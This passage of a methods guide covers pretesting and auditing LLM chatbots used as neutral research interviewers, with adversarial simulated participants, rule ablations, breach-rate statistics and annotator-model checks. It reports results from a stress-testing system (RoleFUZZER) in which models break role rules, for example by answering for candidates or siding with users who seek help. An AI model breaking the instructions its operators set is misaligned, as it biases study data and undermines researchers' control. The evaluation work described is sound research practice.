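Researchers should also decide before testing what failure rate they will accept. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever rate they find, such as 8 percent.

### Difficult participants

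A cooperative simulated participant puts little strain on the rules. The following types put more.

| Participant | Typical message | Rule most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | "Stupid question. Landlords are parasites." | No judgement, no early ending |
| Terse | "Dunno. It's bad." | No suggested answers |
| Seeking agreement | "You have to admit that's unfair." | No praise or endorsement |
| Asking for the chatbot's opinion | "Fine, but how would you vote?", several times | No opinions |
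| Asking for help | "Can you put that better for me?" | No leading content |

The last type comes from the RoleFUZZER results. The job interviewer's breaches clustered where the candidate redirected the conversation, and a typical one was to answer for the candidate. In a study of opinions, this would put the chatbot's words into the data.

Each type needs a supporter and an opponent of rent control whose wording is closely matched, so that the paired comparison for slant can use the same transcripts. That makes ten participants, and six conversations with each gives sixty conversations.

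A model asked to invent difficult users freely would probably miss many kinds. Ghate and colleagues crossed four kinds of request with four ways of pursuing them and four rules to make a grid of 64 combinations. With 240 conversations per test, their system covered at least 89 percent of the grid, while a model that invented users from the rules alone covered between 39 and 69 percent. Using the grid also uncovered 26 percent more types of failure on average. A research team can draw up a smaller grid by hand.

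Background details make simulated people less alike, but whoever writes those details should preferably not have the study in mind. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a system for testing the design of experiments, a model creates 50 simulated people and writes each biography without seeing the study.

### Running, scoring and revising

Each test conversation should run to the planned length, because some failures appear only late. It should also go through the real study software. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) excluded 65 of the 2,050 people who entered their experiment because the connection to the model had technical failures.

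Code can score rules that involve counting. An annotator model can score the rest once researchers have compared its labels with their own, but it will be better at some judgements than others. GPT-5-mini, the judge in RoleFUZZER, agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with one another. For the job interviewer role, it matched them 90 percent of the time on clear breaches but only 61 percent on whether there was any deviation at all. The model is less reliable on small deviations such as a stray "nice", so a team that wants no praise will have to read more transcripts itself.

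The judge also tended to flag a later reply for a breach in an earlier one, which accounted for 10 of its 13 false reports of clear breaches. This error inflates the number of messages with breaches but not the number of conversations that contain one.

Revisions can cause new problems. Kim and colleagues built a GPT-4.1 chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. They lengthened the instruction for disagreeing to keep the model from being too accommodating. The longer version included a claim that people overestimate how much they agree with their own party and an instruction to "Change this misperception". But the study also measured how far apart participants believed the two parties to be, so the revision may have made the arms differ in more than disagreement. After any change, the safest approach is to rerun every test, including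 those the chatbot had already passed, and to compare the prompts of all the arms side by side.

A prompt can also become too closely fitted to its test participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends refining prompts on one set of material and confirming the result on another. For a chatbot, this means holding back perhaps a third of the difficult test participants until the prompt seems finished. If the chatbot fails with them and the team revises the prompt, the next final test needs new participants.

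### The same model with and without each rule

A chatbot that never praises anyone may be following the rule against praise, or the model may not praise people even without it. Researchers can distinguish the two by deleting that rule, leaving everything else unchanged, running the same participants again and comparing the results. The invented figures below show four possible results.

| Conversations with a breach, without the rule | With the rule | Likely explanation |
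|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | The rule works |
| 60% | 58% | The model ignores the rule |
| 5% | 4% | The model behaves this way anyway |
| 5% | 25% | The rule backfires, perhaps by naming what it forbids |

Testing only with the rule in place would make the first and third cases look almost the same. The difference matters a great deal if the researchers later change models, because in the third case the good behaviour came from the old model, and the new one may not share it. The one-question rule in the career-reflection trial with GPT-4o looked like the second case, but the participants and other rules had also changed. A pretest can hold those constant.

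A rule that seems unnecessary with easy participants may still matter with difficult ones, so the comparison should include both. Overlapping rules can also hide each other's effects. In the sample prompt, "exactly one question in each message and nothing else" already excludes praise, so deleting a separate rule against praise would change little. Researchers would have to delete both rules to see whether the model gives praise by default.

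Sixty conversations per version are enough to detect only large effects. When about half the conversations contain a breach, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of around 18 percentage points. Testing a dozen rules this way takes 780 conversations, including 60 with the full prompt. A team that can't run that many should start with the rules its definition of neutrality depends on.

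None of the pretests discussed below made this comparison. RoleFUZZER, for example, compared ways of searching for failures, but always with the role's rules in place.

### How many clean conversations are enough

If 60 test conversations contain no breach, the true breach rate could still be close to 5 percent. When a fraction p of conversations contain a breach, the chance of seeing n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n (the rule of three), which for 60 conversations is a breach rate of 5 percent. In a study with 500 participants, that rate would mean 25 conversations with a breach. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 clean conversations.

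The rule assumes that each conversation is with a different person drawn from the population the study will recruit. Sixty conversations with ten simulated participants, six with each, provide less information than sixty conversations with sixty different participants, because conversations with the same participant will resemble one another.

A low breach rate per message can also affect many conversations. If the chatbot breaks a rule in a fraction q of its turns, and the breaches are independent, the share of conversations with at least one breach over 14 chatbot turns is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁴. A rate of 1 percent per turn affects about 13 percent of conversations, and a rate of 5 percent affects about 51 percent. A chatbot reported to follow the rule in 95 percent of messages may therefore have broken it with about half the participants.

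Breaches are often not independent. Some participants keep provoking them, and one lapse may make the next more likely. In the RoleFUZZER interviews with Claude Haiku 4.5, the chatbot had at least partly broken the rule under test by its first turn in 29 percent of cases. By the seventh turn the figure was 56 percent, compared with the 91 percent expected if every later turn had carried the same independent risk. Scenarios that had once produced a clear breach also tended to do so again. When the system varied them, 41 percent of the new versions led to another clear breach, although there were only 14 of them. Across all of Haiku's interviews, 10 percent had a clear breach by the seventh turn.

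When breaches cluster, fewer participants experience one than the formula predicts, but those who do experience more of them. At a rate of 5 percent per turn, the chatbot might break the rule at every turn with one participant in twenty and never with the rest. Clustering therefore makes treatment less equal, particularly if the affected participants share a political view. The test report should give the share of conversations with a breach, the number of breaches in each, and the type of participant.

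### RoleFUZZER's job interviewer

Ghate and colleagues tested three models as job interviewers, running 240 simulated conversations of eight turns each with every model. The table gives the share of conversations with any deviation from a rule, followed by the share with a clear breach.

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemma4-31B-it | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and neutrality | 18.1%, 6.3% | 2.1%, 0% | 1.5%, 0% |
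| Structured assessment | 95.4%, 81.1% | 27.2%, 11.1% | 62.5%, 19.0% |
| Confidentiality | 33.2%, 3.4% | 39.1%, 6.4% | 31.5%, 6.0% |
| Staying in the role of assessor | 97.1%, 44.5% | 71.5%, 9.4% | 73.0%, 5.5% |

The good result in the first row tells us little about how a model handles opinions or praise, because "neutrality" here means ignoring characteristics such as age and family status. The other rows are more relevant to research interviews. The models struggled most when the candidate wanted help, such as a better answer or feedback on how the interview was going, and the rules required them to withhold it. Ghate and colleagues suggest that a model trained to be helpful sides with the user in such conflicts. An interviewer faces the same conflict when a research participant asks, "Is that the kind of thing you're looking for?"

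These rates don't predict how the models would perform in real interviews, because the system designed its scenarios to put pressure on particular rules and devoted a growing share of each test to variations on scenarios that had already caused problems. All the conversations were in English, and eight turns are too few to show much about drift. But the large differences between models are a good reason to test the exact model a study will use.

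### Checks in published experiments

Kim and colleagues tested whether their GPT-4.1 chatbot would stay civil when participants were rude. A model wrote hostile and civil messages as Democrats and Republicans, and the chatbot replied to each message in all four of its roles, for a total of 64 short conversations per topic. Reusing the messages was good practice because any difference between replies to the same message then came from the role or from chance. An automated toxicity detector scored the replies from 0 to 1. The highest score was 0.27, and scores below 0.30 count as non-toxic according to the detector's documentation.

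The test shows that the model didn't answer insults with insults, at least in a single reply. Participants in the actual experiment could exchange up to four rounds of messages. The researchers scored the model's replies from those exchanges afterwards and found similar results. A toxicity score also can't detect praise, leading questions or a polite but one-sided argument.

One researcher then read 100 of the simulated replies and judged that 97 clearly matched the assigned party and stance. Yet in the experiment, 1,456 of 1,983 participants, or 73 percent, passed the manipulation check, a question testing whether people noticed what the experimenters had varied. The rest may not have paid attention, or the chatbot may have become less clear after its first reply. The pretest can't show which, because it covered only the first reply and one team member did all the coding.

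Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, ran their manipulation check before the main study. They built eight GPT-4o chatbots to raise money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. In a first test, a program sent every chatbot the message "tell me more" ten times per conversation, and the researchers counted certain kinds of words in the 800 replies. The counts clearly distinguished the optimistic chatbots from the pessimistic ones. They hardly distinguished the authoritative chatbots from the submissive ones, except that the submissive ones used "I" and "me" more often. The statistics appear to compare only eight averages, one per chatbot, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

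They then had 193 people chat with one of the chatbots for three minutes and identify its traits. People recognised the attitude 88.6 percent of the time, the reasoning style 73.6 percent and the level of authority 59.1 percent. For the two chatbots that were both optimistic and submissive, only about a quarter of people recognised the submissiveness. There had already been signs of this problem in the word counts. Genç and colleagues nevertheless used all eight chatbots in the main study, which makes any null result for authority hard to interpret, since many participants may never have noticed the trait.

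To check a neutral chatbot, researchers could ask pilot participants which side it seemed to favour, with "neither" and "not sure" among the options. If supporters and opponents of rent control each think it favoured the other side, it may still be balanced, but if both groups name the same side, the researchers should look for a slant. This check measures only perception, and people often miss a slant that influences them.

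*Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a check, this time of emotional neutrality in a ChatGPT-3.5 help-desk chatbot instructed to stay stoic and focus on the problem. A program that scores the sentiment of words rated 63 of the chatbot's 68 replies, or 92.6 percent, close to zero. The replies came from the study's 30 participants' conversations, so the check was too late to fix the chatbot before they used it. Most of the participants were friends and family. The chatbot was also discussing computer faults, such as Word crashing, and might have sounded neutral without the instruction. If the other 7.4 percent of replies were independent lapses, about two thirds of conversations with 14 chatbot replies would contain at least one.

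### What simulated participants can't show

Simulated participants expose failures well, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often those failures will occur with real people. Making them believable takes some work. In RoleFUZZER, a second model had 16 percent of the simulated users' messages rewritten before the chatbot saw them, and human raters then found 87 percent of the messages natural enough. *UnexpectedParrots* cites earlier work in which simulated people showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion", meaning they answered more accurately than real people do. Such a participant will seldom misunderstand "rent control", so the chatbot's scripted definition may go untested.

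An undecided participant is particularly hard to simulate. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told a model that a user liked or avoided risk, then had it choose as that user between, for example, a bright orange phone case and a grey one. Changing the user's attitude to risk also changed the choice of colour. When the description added that the user preferred muted colours, the choice shifted in at most 3.6 percent of test cases, but when it said that the user had no preference, the choice shifted in 37.7 to 76.3 percent, depending on which of five open models played the user. The models could correctly report that the user had no preference, so asking a simulated participant whether it is neutral doesn't show whether it will choose neutrally.

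A simulated landlord with "no view on rent control" may still argue like a mild opponent. Changing a simulated participant from supporter to opponent may also change how polite or educated they sound. If the chatbot treats the two differently, researchers can't tell whether it reacted to the opinion or to the way it was expressed. This is less of a problem when researchers compare a prompt with and without a rule, because the same simulated participants appear in both versions.

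For comparisons between political sides, messages written by hand are safer than simulated participants, as long as the messages differ only in the opinion. But they can't respond to what the chatbot says, which becomes awkward after a few turns. It makes sense to use handwritten messages for comparisons and simulated participants to look for unexpected failures.

There is still little evidence that such rehearsals improve studies. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how simulated material helps them reflect on their methods before collecting data. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) address a similar uncertainty about survey questions by registering GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before any person had answered them. Researchers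 using a chatbot could likewise record the breach rates from their simulations before launch and compare them with the rates among real participants.

A small pilot with real people is therefore still necessary. It will catch common problems but not rare ones, since 20 conversations without a breach are compatible with a true breach rate of about 14 percent.

### What to freeze and record

The test results apply only to the exact setup that produced them. Lin warns against carrying results over from one model to another and lists what researchers should document. For a chatbot study, the record should include:

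- the provider, the dated snapshot of the model and the dates of use
- the temperature and any other settings that affect the replies
- the exact prompts, including reminders, scripted replies and the instructions for any second model
- the version of the study software and the raw text of every test conversation
- the language of the prompt and of the interviews, with separate tests for each language

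Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make replies fully repeatable. Lin attributes the remaining variation to small numerical differences, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced updates to the model. Testers should therefore run each scenario several times at the temperature the study will use. They should also check that their software doesn't store replies and reuse them for identical messages, because ten test conversations could then be copies of one.

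Another risk is that some services automatically switch a conversation to a different model when the first is unavailable. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a second model writes only the last of three replies. The share of conversations that satisfied every instruction changed by between −8 and +13 percentage points, depending on the pair of models, compared with having the second model write all three. Even an improvement is a problem in an experiment if only some participants get it. Researchers should turn off automatic switching where they can and log which model wrote each message.

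Some instructions may be invisible to the researcher. Consumer chat apps can add the vendor's own system prompt, memories of earlier chats or a user's custom instructions, so a study should use the developer interface instead. Even there, the vendor's rules can take priority over the researcher's, and the vendor may change them without notice. The team can save whatever the vendor publishes about its rules and repeat a fixed set of test conversations at launch and weekly during the study. If the breach rate jumps when the team has changed nothing, the service has probably changed, and the team should pause recruitment until the chatbot passes the full set of tests again.

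## Auditing transcripts and dealing with breaches

A chatbot that passed every test before launch may still break its rules with real participants, so researchers also have to check the transcripts afterwards. With older, rule-based chatbots, experts could review every prewritten message once, before launch. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, point out that a language model's replies vary between users and conversations, much as a human therapist's do, so assessing its fidelity takes many conversations. They had ten psychotherapists rate 48 conversations between a GPT-4o chatbot and simulated patients, a number set by the therapists' available time. A study with hundreds of participants produces far more text than experts can read, so an annotator model does most of the labelling and people check a sample of its work.

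### A codebook and two coders

The audit of the career-reflection trial is a good one to copy because Nepal and colleagues documented each step.

1. They wrote a codebook defining nine things the chatbot could do in a turn, such as praising, giving advice or asking an open question. A turn could receive several labels, and the average was 2.8.
2. Two people coded the same 40 turns, compared their labels and revised the definitions where they had disagreed.
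3. The two coders then independently labelled 200 new turns, 100 by the chatbot and 100 by participants. The researchers calculated agreement separately for each label.
4. Four language models labelled the same turns with the help of the codebook and some worked examples. A model could take on a label only if it agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other.
5. The models that qualified labelled all 17,930 turns.

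In the second step, researchers usually find that a definition is less clear than it seemed. In an audit of the rent control interview, one coder might count "Thank you for telling me that" as praise and the other as ordinary politeness. Researchers have to settle such cases in the codebook before the real coding starts, because a decision made halfway through would apply to only some of the conversations.

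Coders also need enough context. Nepal and colleagues showed their coders each turn with the two turns before it, which is enough to recognise praise or a stacked question but not a leading question. For example, a question about landlords' repair costs is leading if the participant never mentioned repairs, but she may have mentioned them ten turns earlier. To identify leading questions, coders and annotator models have to see the whole conversation up to that point.

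### Cohen's kappa and rare breaches

Two coders will agree on some turns by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each applied the label at random but at their usual rate. In the career trial's sample, the published statistics imply that the coders agreed about praise in 86 of the 100 chatbot turns. Praise was present in roughly half the turns, so the coders would have agreed about half the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72.

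For challenges, they agreed more often, on about 93% of turns. But two people who rarely use a label will agree on most turns whatever they read, because both nearly always say "no". Chance agreement here was about 0.894, so kappa is only (0.93 − 0.894) / (1 − 0.894) = 0.34.

Nepal and colleagues therefore also report a version of kappa that adjusts for rarity, calculated as twice the observed agreement minus 1. It is 0.86 for challenges and 0.72 for praise, which makes challenges look like the easier label. The figure for challenges is too generous, because most of the agreement was about turns in which neither coder saw a challenge. The two versions of kappa together imply that each coder saw a challenge in five or six turns on average, and that they agreed on only about two of the roughly nine turns that at least one of them flagged.

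Most audits of neutral chatbots will find few breaches, because the chatbots mostly follow their instructions. Nepal and colleagues rightly note that the precision of an agreement estimate depends on how many turns people code, not on their share of the total. For a rare breach, though, it depends mainly on how many of the coded turns contain that breach. Researchers can add turns that are likely to contain it, for example by having a model pick out suspicious ones. They should keep these turns separate from the random sample, because turns chosen for being suspicious can't be used to estimate how common breaches are.

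### Choosing an annotator model

Nepal and colleagues ended up using two models as annotators. GPT-5.6-luna-pro, a mid-priced model, qualified for ten of the twelve labels. They used Claude Sonnet 5 for the other two, which were challenges by the chatbot and insights by the participant. Both require judging whether an idea came from the participant or the chatbot.

| Label | Kappa between the two humans | Kappa between annotator and humans |
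|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Demand for a decision | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Praise | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Stacked questions | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Advice | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Participant's insight | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Challenge | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The two columns aren't comparable, because the researchers tested the models only on turns where both people had given the same answer (86 to 96 percent of turns, depending on the label). This removed the hardest cases, so the models' higher scores don't show that they agree with people better than people agree with each other. A model that scores 0.95 for praise on the clear cases will probably do worse on the whole set of transcripts.

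The admission rule was also most lenient for the label that people found hardest, because a model only had to come within 0.05 of the agreement between the humans. For challenges, a score of 0.29 would have been enough, and Grok 4.5 would have passed with 0.39. The researchers chose a much better model than their rule required, but Claude Sonnet 5's score of 0.85 is based on only a handful of turns that contained a challenge. A fixed minimum, such as 0.7 on at least 30 real examples of the breach, would make the rule safer.

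As a further check, both models labelled every turn. On the ten labels GPT-5.6-luna-pro was responsible for, the kappa between the two models ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 across the trial's two runs. This agreement makes it less likely that a result depends on one model's quirks, although both models can make the same mistakes.

### Breaches that annotators miss

An annotator can be reliable on average and still miss many breaches. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, GPT-5.4-mini labelled sessions between older adults and an assistant that ran on a GPT-4o speech model. It marked 455 of the assistant's 4,338 turns, or 10.5 percent, as "drift". (The study uses the word for any departure from the session plan, at whatever point it occurs.)

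A researcher who had not seen these labels then coded 12 sessions by hand, and a colleague reviewed the disagreements. They found 30 turns with drift. The model had marked 15 of these and no others. If it missed half of such turns across all sessions, the true rate would be about 21 percent.

In a second check, on 36 other sessions, the model's average estimate of the drift rate was 2 percentage points higher than the humans', so it didn't undercount overall there. But it often disagreed with the humans about which sessions had the drift. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the two had given every session the same rate, was only 0.22. The two checks leave it unclear whether the true rate is closer to 10 or 20 percent, and the researchers treat their drift results as exploratory.

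The model's kappa across all labels was a respectable 0.70, but researchers who looked only at that figure would not have known that the label for breaches was the weak one.

Researchers can correct for an annotator's known errors. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) did this for ratings of human therapists in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*. Experts had rated 30 therapy sessions, and small open models rated those and another 288. The correction, called prediction-powered inference, measures how far off the model is on the expert-rated sessions and adjusts its average on the rest by that amount.

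Suppose an annotator finds praise in 20 percent of 5,000 chatbot turns. Researchers code 200 randomly chosen turns by hand and find praise in 52 of them (26 percent). The annotator marked 42 of the same 200 (21 percent), having missed 14 and wrongly flagged 4. The correction adds the 5-point difference to the original 20 percent, which gives an estimate of 25 percent. The margin of error is about 4 points, compared with 6 if the researchers had used only the hand-coded turns. Both margins are somewhat too small, because turns from the same conversation resemble one another. Lin warns that treating such observations as independent exaggerates statistical significance.

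Pillai and colleagues also tested ways of prompting the annotator. Qwen3.5-9B did best when it was asked about only six criteria at a time and extracted the relevant passages before giving a score. Its balanced accuracy was then 0.72, compared with 0.67 when it gave the score first (guessing would score 0.50). The order made a bigger difference for a larger Gemma model and almost none for a smaller one. Even 0.72 is modest, so the correction matters more than the choice of prompt.

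When comparing two arms, researchers should calculate the annotator's errors separately for each. An annotator might catch effusive praise from a flattering chatbot but miss the occasional "makes sense" from a neutral one, which would make the neutral chatbot look more neutral than it was. Researchers shouldn't tell the human coders which arm a turn comes from, though the coders may sometimes be able to guess from the text.

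### How breaches shrink an effect

Suppose an experiment compares a chatbot that argues for rent control with a neutral one. If the neutral chatbot always stayed neutral, support for rent control would end up 6 points higher in the persuasive arm, on a scale from 0 to 100. But in a fifth of the neutral conversations, the chatbot responds to requests for its opinion by arguing for rent control just as the persuasive one does. Those participants' support also rises by 6 points, which raises the neutral arm's average by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points and reduces the measured gap to 4.8.

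In general, if a share b of the neutral conversations act like the persuasive arm,

measured gap = (1 − b) × true gap.

The result is the same if every neutral conversation contains a fifth of the persuasion. A smaller gap is also harder to detect. The sample size needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so this study would need about 56 percent more participants to have the same chance of finding the effect (6² / 4.8² ≈ 1.56).

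Breaches can also widen the gap. If the neutral chatbot argued against rent control in those conversations, and just as persuasively, the measured gap would grow to 7.2 points. Researchers therefore need to know how many breaches there were and which way they pushed people.

Dividing 4.8 by 0.8 gives a true effect of 6 only if a breached conversation has the full persuasive effect and an unbreached one has none. Researchers can't establish this from the transcripts, so the figure can serve as a rough guide but shouldn't replace the measured result.

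### Why dropping the bad transcripts is risky

Deleting the conversations in which the chatbot broke its rules may bias the sample. Participants help to cause breaches, for example by repeatedly asking for the chatbot's opinion, and people who do this may also differ from the rest in their politics.

In the same example, a fifth of the participants in each arm keep pressing the chatbot for its opinion, and the neutral chatbot states one to everyone who presses it. The persuasive arguments add 6 points to anyone's support for rent control. Without those arguments, participants who don't press would average 50 points, while those who press would average 80 if they are strong supporters or 20 if they are strong opponents.

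| | Supporters press the chatbot | Opponents press the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arm, average support | 62.0 | 50.0 |
| Neutral arm, everyone | 57.2 | 45.2 |
| Neutral arm, breaches deleted | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gap with everyone | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Gap after deletion | 12.0 | 0.0 |

With everyone included, the estimated effect is 4.8 points in both cases. Deleting the breached conversations changes the estimate to either twice the true effect or zero. The deletion removes the strongest supporters or opponents from the neutral arm but leaves the same kind of people in the persuasive arm, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

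Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, describe this as a common mistake. Researchers make it whenever they select or adjust on something that the treatment could have affected. The treatment can affect whether a conversation contains a breach, since the conversation is the treatment.

Excluding conversations with breaches is most like dropping participants who fail a manipulation check. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had done this. They show that it can bias comparisons between arms even when failure rates are equal, because different kinds of people may fail in each arm. If 10 percent of conversations in each of two arms had breaches, excluding them could therefore still leave the arms with different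 kinds of participants.

They also repeated a survey experiment about nuclear weapons with 2,733 people, without excluding anyone. The original study reported that approval of a nuclear strike rose steadily as nuclear weapons became more effective relative to conventional ones. In the full sample, approval was practically the same whether the nuclear advantage was moderate or large. Some of the people the original design would have excluded had mistaken a moderate advantage for a large one.

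The safest main analysis keeps every participant in their assigned arm (an intention-to-treat analysis). It estimates the effect of the chatbots as they behaved, including any breaches. This may not be the effect the researchers meant to study, but random assignment protects the estimate from the bias shown in the table.

Researchers who want to know the effect in conversations without a breach can use a method from Aronow and colleagues, which puts bounds on the effect among people who would pass a check in any arm. In the example, they would compare the 80 percent of neutral conversations without a breach with the persuasive arm twice, once after removing its highest 20 percent of scores and once after removing its lowest 20 percent. If everyone in each group had the group's average score, the effect would lie between 6 and 13.5 points when supporters do the pressing, and between −1.5 and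 6 when opponents do. Both ranges contain the true value but are too wide to be much use, though a lower breach rate would narrow them.

Researchers can safely exclude people who fail an attention check that comes before the chatbot's first message, because the chatbot can't have influenced whether they passed. If researchers find a serious fault in an early look at the transcripts, they can also stop the study, repair the chatbot and start again with new participants, as long as they report the abandoned part. They should decide what breach rate would trigger a restart before they see any outcomes.

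In an interview study with no arms to compare, a leading question from the chatbot biases the answers that follow it. Researchers can mark those answers and report the findings with and without them. If participants mention tenants' hardship mainly after the chatbot has brought it up, the theme probably came from the chatbot. Deleting whole interviews would again remove a particular kind of participant.

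### Outcomes in the career trial

The career trial shows why a clean audit wouldn't settle whether a chatbot influenced people. The chatbot group ended slightly less committed than the group that filled in a form. In the larger run, the standardised differences were −0.07 for making career commitments, −0.07 for identifying with them and +0.04 for career doubt. The chatbot group also scored higher on career flexibility (+0.06), which some people would consider a benefit.

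Nepal and colleagues looked for chatbot behaviour that might explain this. In 48 tests, they found no reliable link between a day's conversation and how participants felt that evening. They then ran 32 tests of whether a participant's conversations as a whole predicted their final scores, and one result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants whom the chatbot had asked more often to settle on a goal, obstacle, strategy or step reported more career doubt. After adjustment for age, gender and initial doubt, those who received one standard deviation more of these requests scored 0.25 standard deviations higher in doubt (95 percent interval 0.14 to 0.36).

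The amount of praise people received didn't predict any outcome the trial measured. People who received more praise seemed at first to have more doubts, but they had been more doubtful to begin with, and the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that. However, the chatbot praised everyone at least some of the time, so the data can't show what would have happened without praise.

The chatbot demanded decisions because its system prompt told it to have participants settle on something in each activity. The form also asked for these decisions, but only once, and it accepted any answer. Of the 1,145 chatbot demands that got an answer, 15 percent got one that wasn't a decision, such as "a combination of both", and the chatbot almost always repeated the question. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. The annotator model rated how certain people sounded about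 these commitments at 3.82 out of 5 on average, about half a point lower than for other decisions.

A chatbot can therefore follow its prompt and still influence people. An audit that only counted breaches would have recorded the demands for a decision as compliant. The transcripts were also misleading because participants sounded slightly more certain, on average, at the end of a session than at the beginning, and their doubts appeared only in the surveys.

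The link between demands and doubt is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. The chatbot asked again when people hesitated, so indecisive participants received more demands and may have ended up with more doubt anyway. Adjusting for their initial doubt removes only part of this problem. The link was also weaker (β = 0.13) without the planning activity, which had the most demands, and it wasn't statistically reliable in the smaller student run (β = 0.10).

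The evidence that repeated asking was to blame is weaker still. The number of repeated demands, counted separately, had no reliable link with doubt (β = 0.12). Two predictions the researchers wrote down in advance also failed. People who faced more demands didn't list more career options at the end, and they weren't reliably more troubled by conflicting advice from others. Nepal and colleagues call decision pressure the best-supported explanation in their data, but not a proven cause. An experiment could test it by randomly assigning participants to either a chatbot that asks once or one that asks again.

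A chatbot meant to interview neutrally may still influence participants if it keeps asking after they say "I don't know". Asking someone three times whether they support rent control may produce a position they didn't hold before, even if every question is open and free of praise.

### What a paper should report

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026), published in the journal Nature Human Behaviour in July, introduced GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for describing studies that use language models. According to GUIDE-LLM's *Expert panel* page, 80 researchers were behind it, from fields including psychology, political science and computer science. Several of its 14 core items cover details that the team should have recorded before launch, such as the model version, settings and prompts. Researchers also have to state whether the model could remember earlier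 conversations, whether they changed the prompts in response to early results, and whether people checked the model's output and, if so, how they chose what to check and how well they agreed.

GUIDE-LLM recommends filling in the checklist during the research, because details such as model versions are easy to lose. It also recommends attaching the checklist to the paper as supplementary material.

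However, the checklist makes sharing conversation transcripts optional and has no item on how often the model followed its instructions. The item on human checks comes closest, but a paper could answer it fully without giving a breach rate, leaving readers unable to tell whether the chatbot followed the paper's reported instructions.

A paper that relies on a neutral chatbot should therefore add a few things.

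| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The definition of a breach for each rule | "No praise" may or may not cover "Great" |
| Share of turns and share of conversations with a breach | A low rate per turn can affect many people |
| Both rates for each arm and each political side | Unequal breaches can create or hide a difference |
| Human agreement for each rule, with the number of real breaches in the sample | An overall kappa can hide a weak label |
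| The annotator's misses and false alarms | Readers can correct the breach rate |
| Every exclusion, and whether it depended on the conversation | Exclusions of this kind can bias the comparison |
| Results with everyone in their assigned arm | Random assignment protects only this comparison |

Full transcripts are the best evidence, but researchers can't always publish them. Nepal and colleagues found no direct identifiers in theirs, yet they kept the text within the team because people had mentioned schools, employers and the first names of friends and family. They shared the codebook and both prompts instead. Publishing the labels for every turn, without the text, would let others recalculate the breach rates.

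In a paper, most of this fits into one paragraph. The figures here are invented.

The neutral chatbot held 200 conversations, 100 with supporters of rent control and 100 with opponents. An annotator model found praise in 2 percent of the chatbot's 2,800 turns. Two coders checked 300 random turns and found praise in nine. The model had marked six of those nine and no others in the sample. Correcting for the missed turns raises the rate to 3 percent. The model found praise in 19 percent of conversations with supporters and 11 percent of those with opponents. The main analysis keeps every participant in their assigned arm.

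This paragraph shows that praise was rare, that the annotator missed about a third of it, and that supporters may have received more of it than opponents. With 100 conversations on each side, the difference between 19 and 11 percent could be due to chance.
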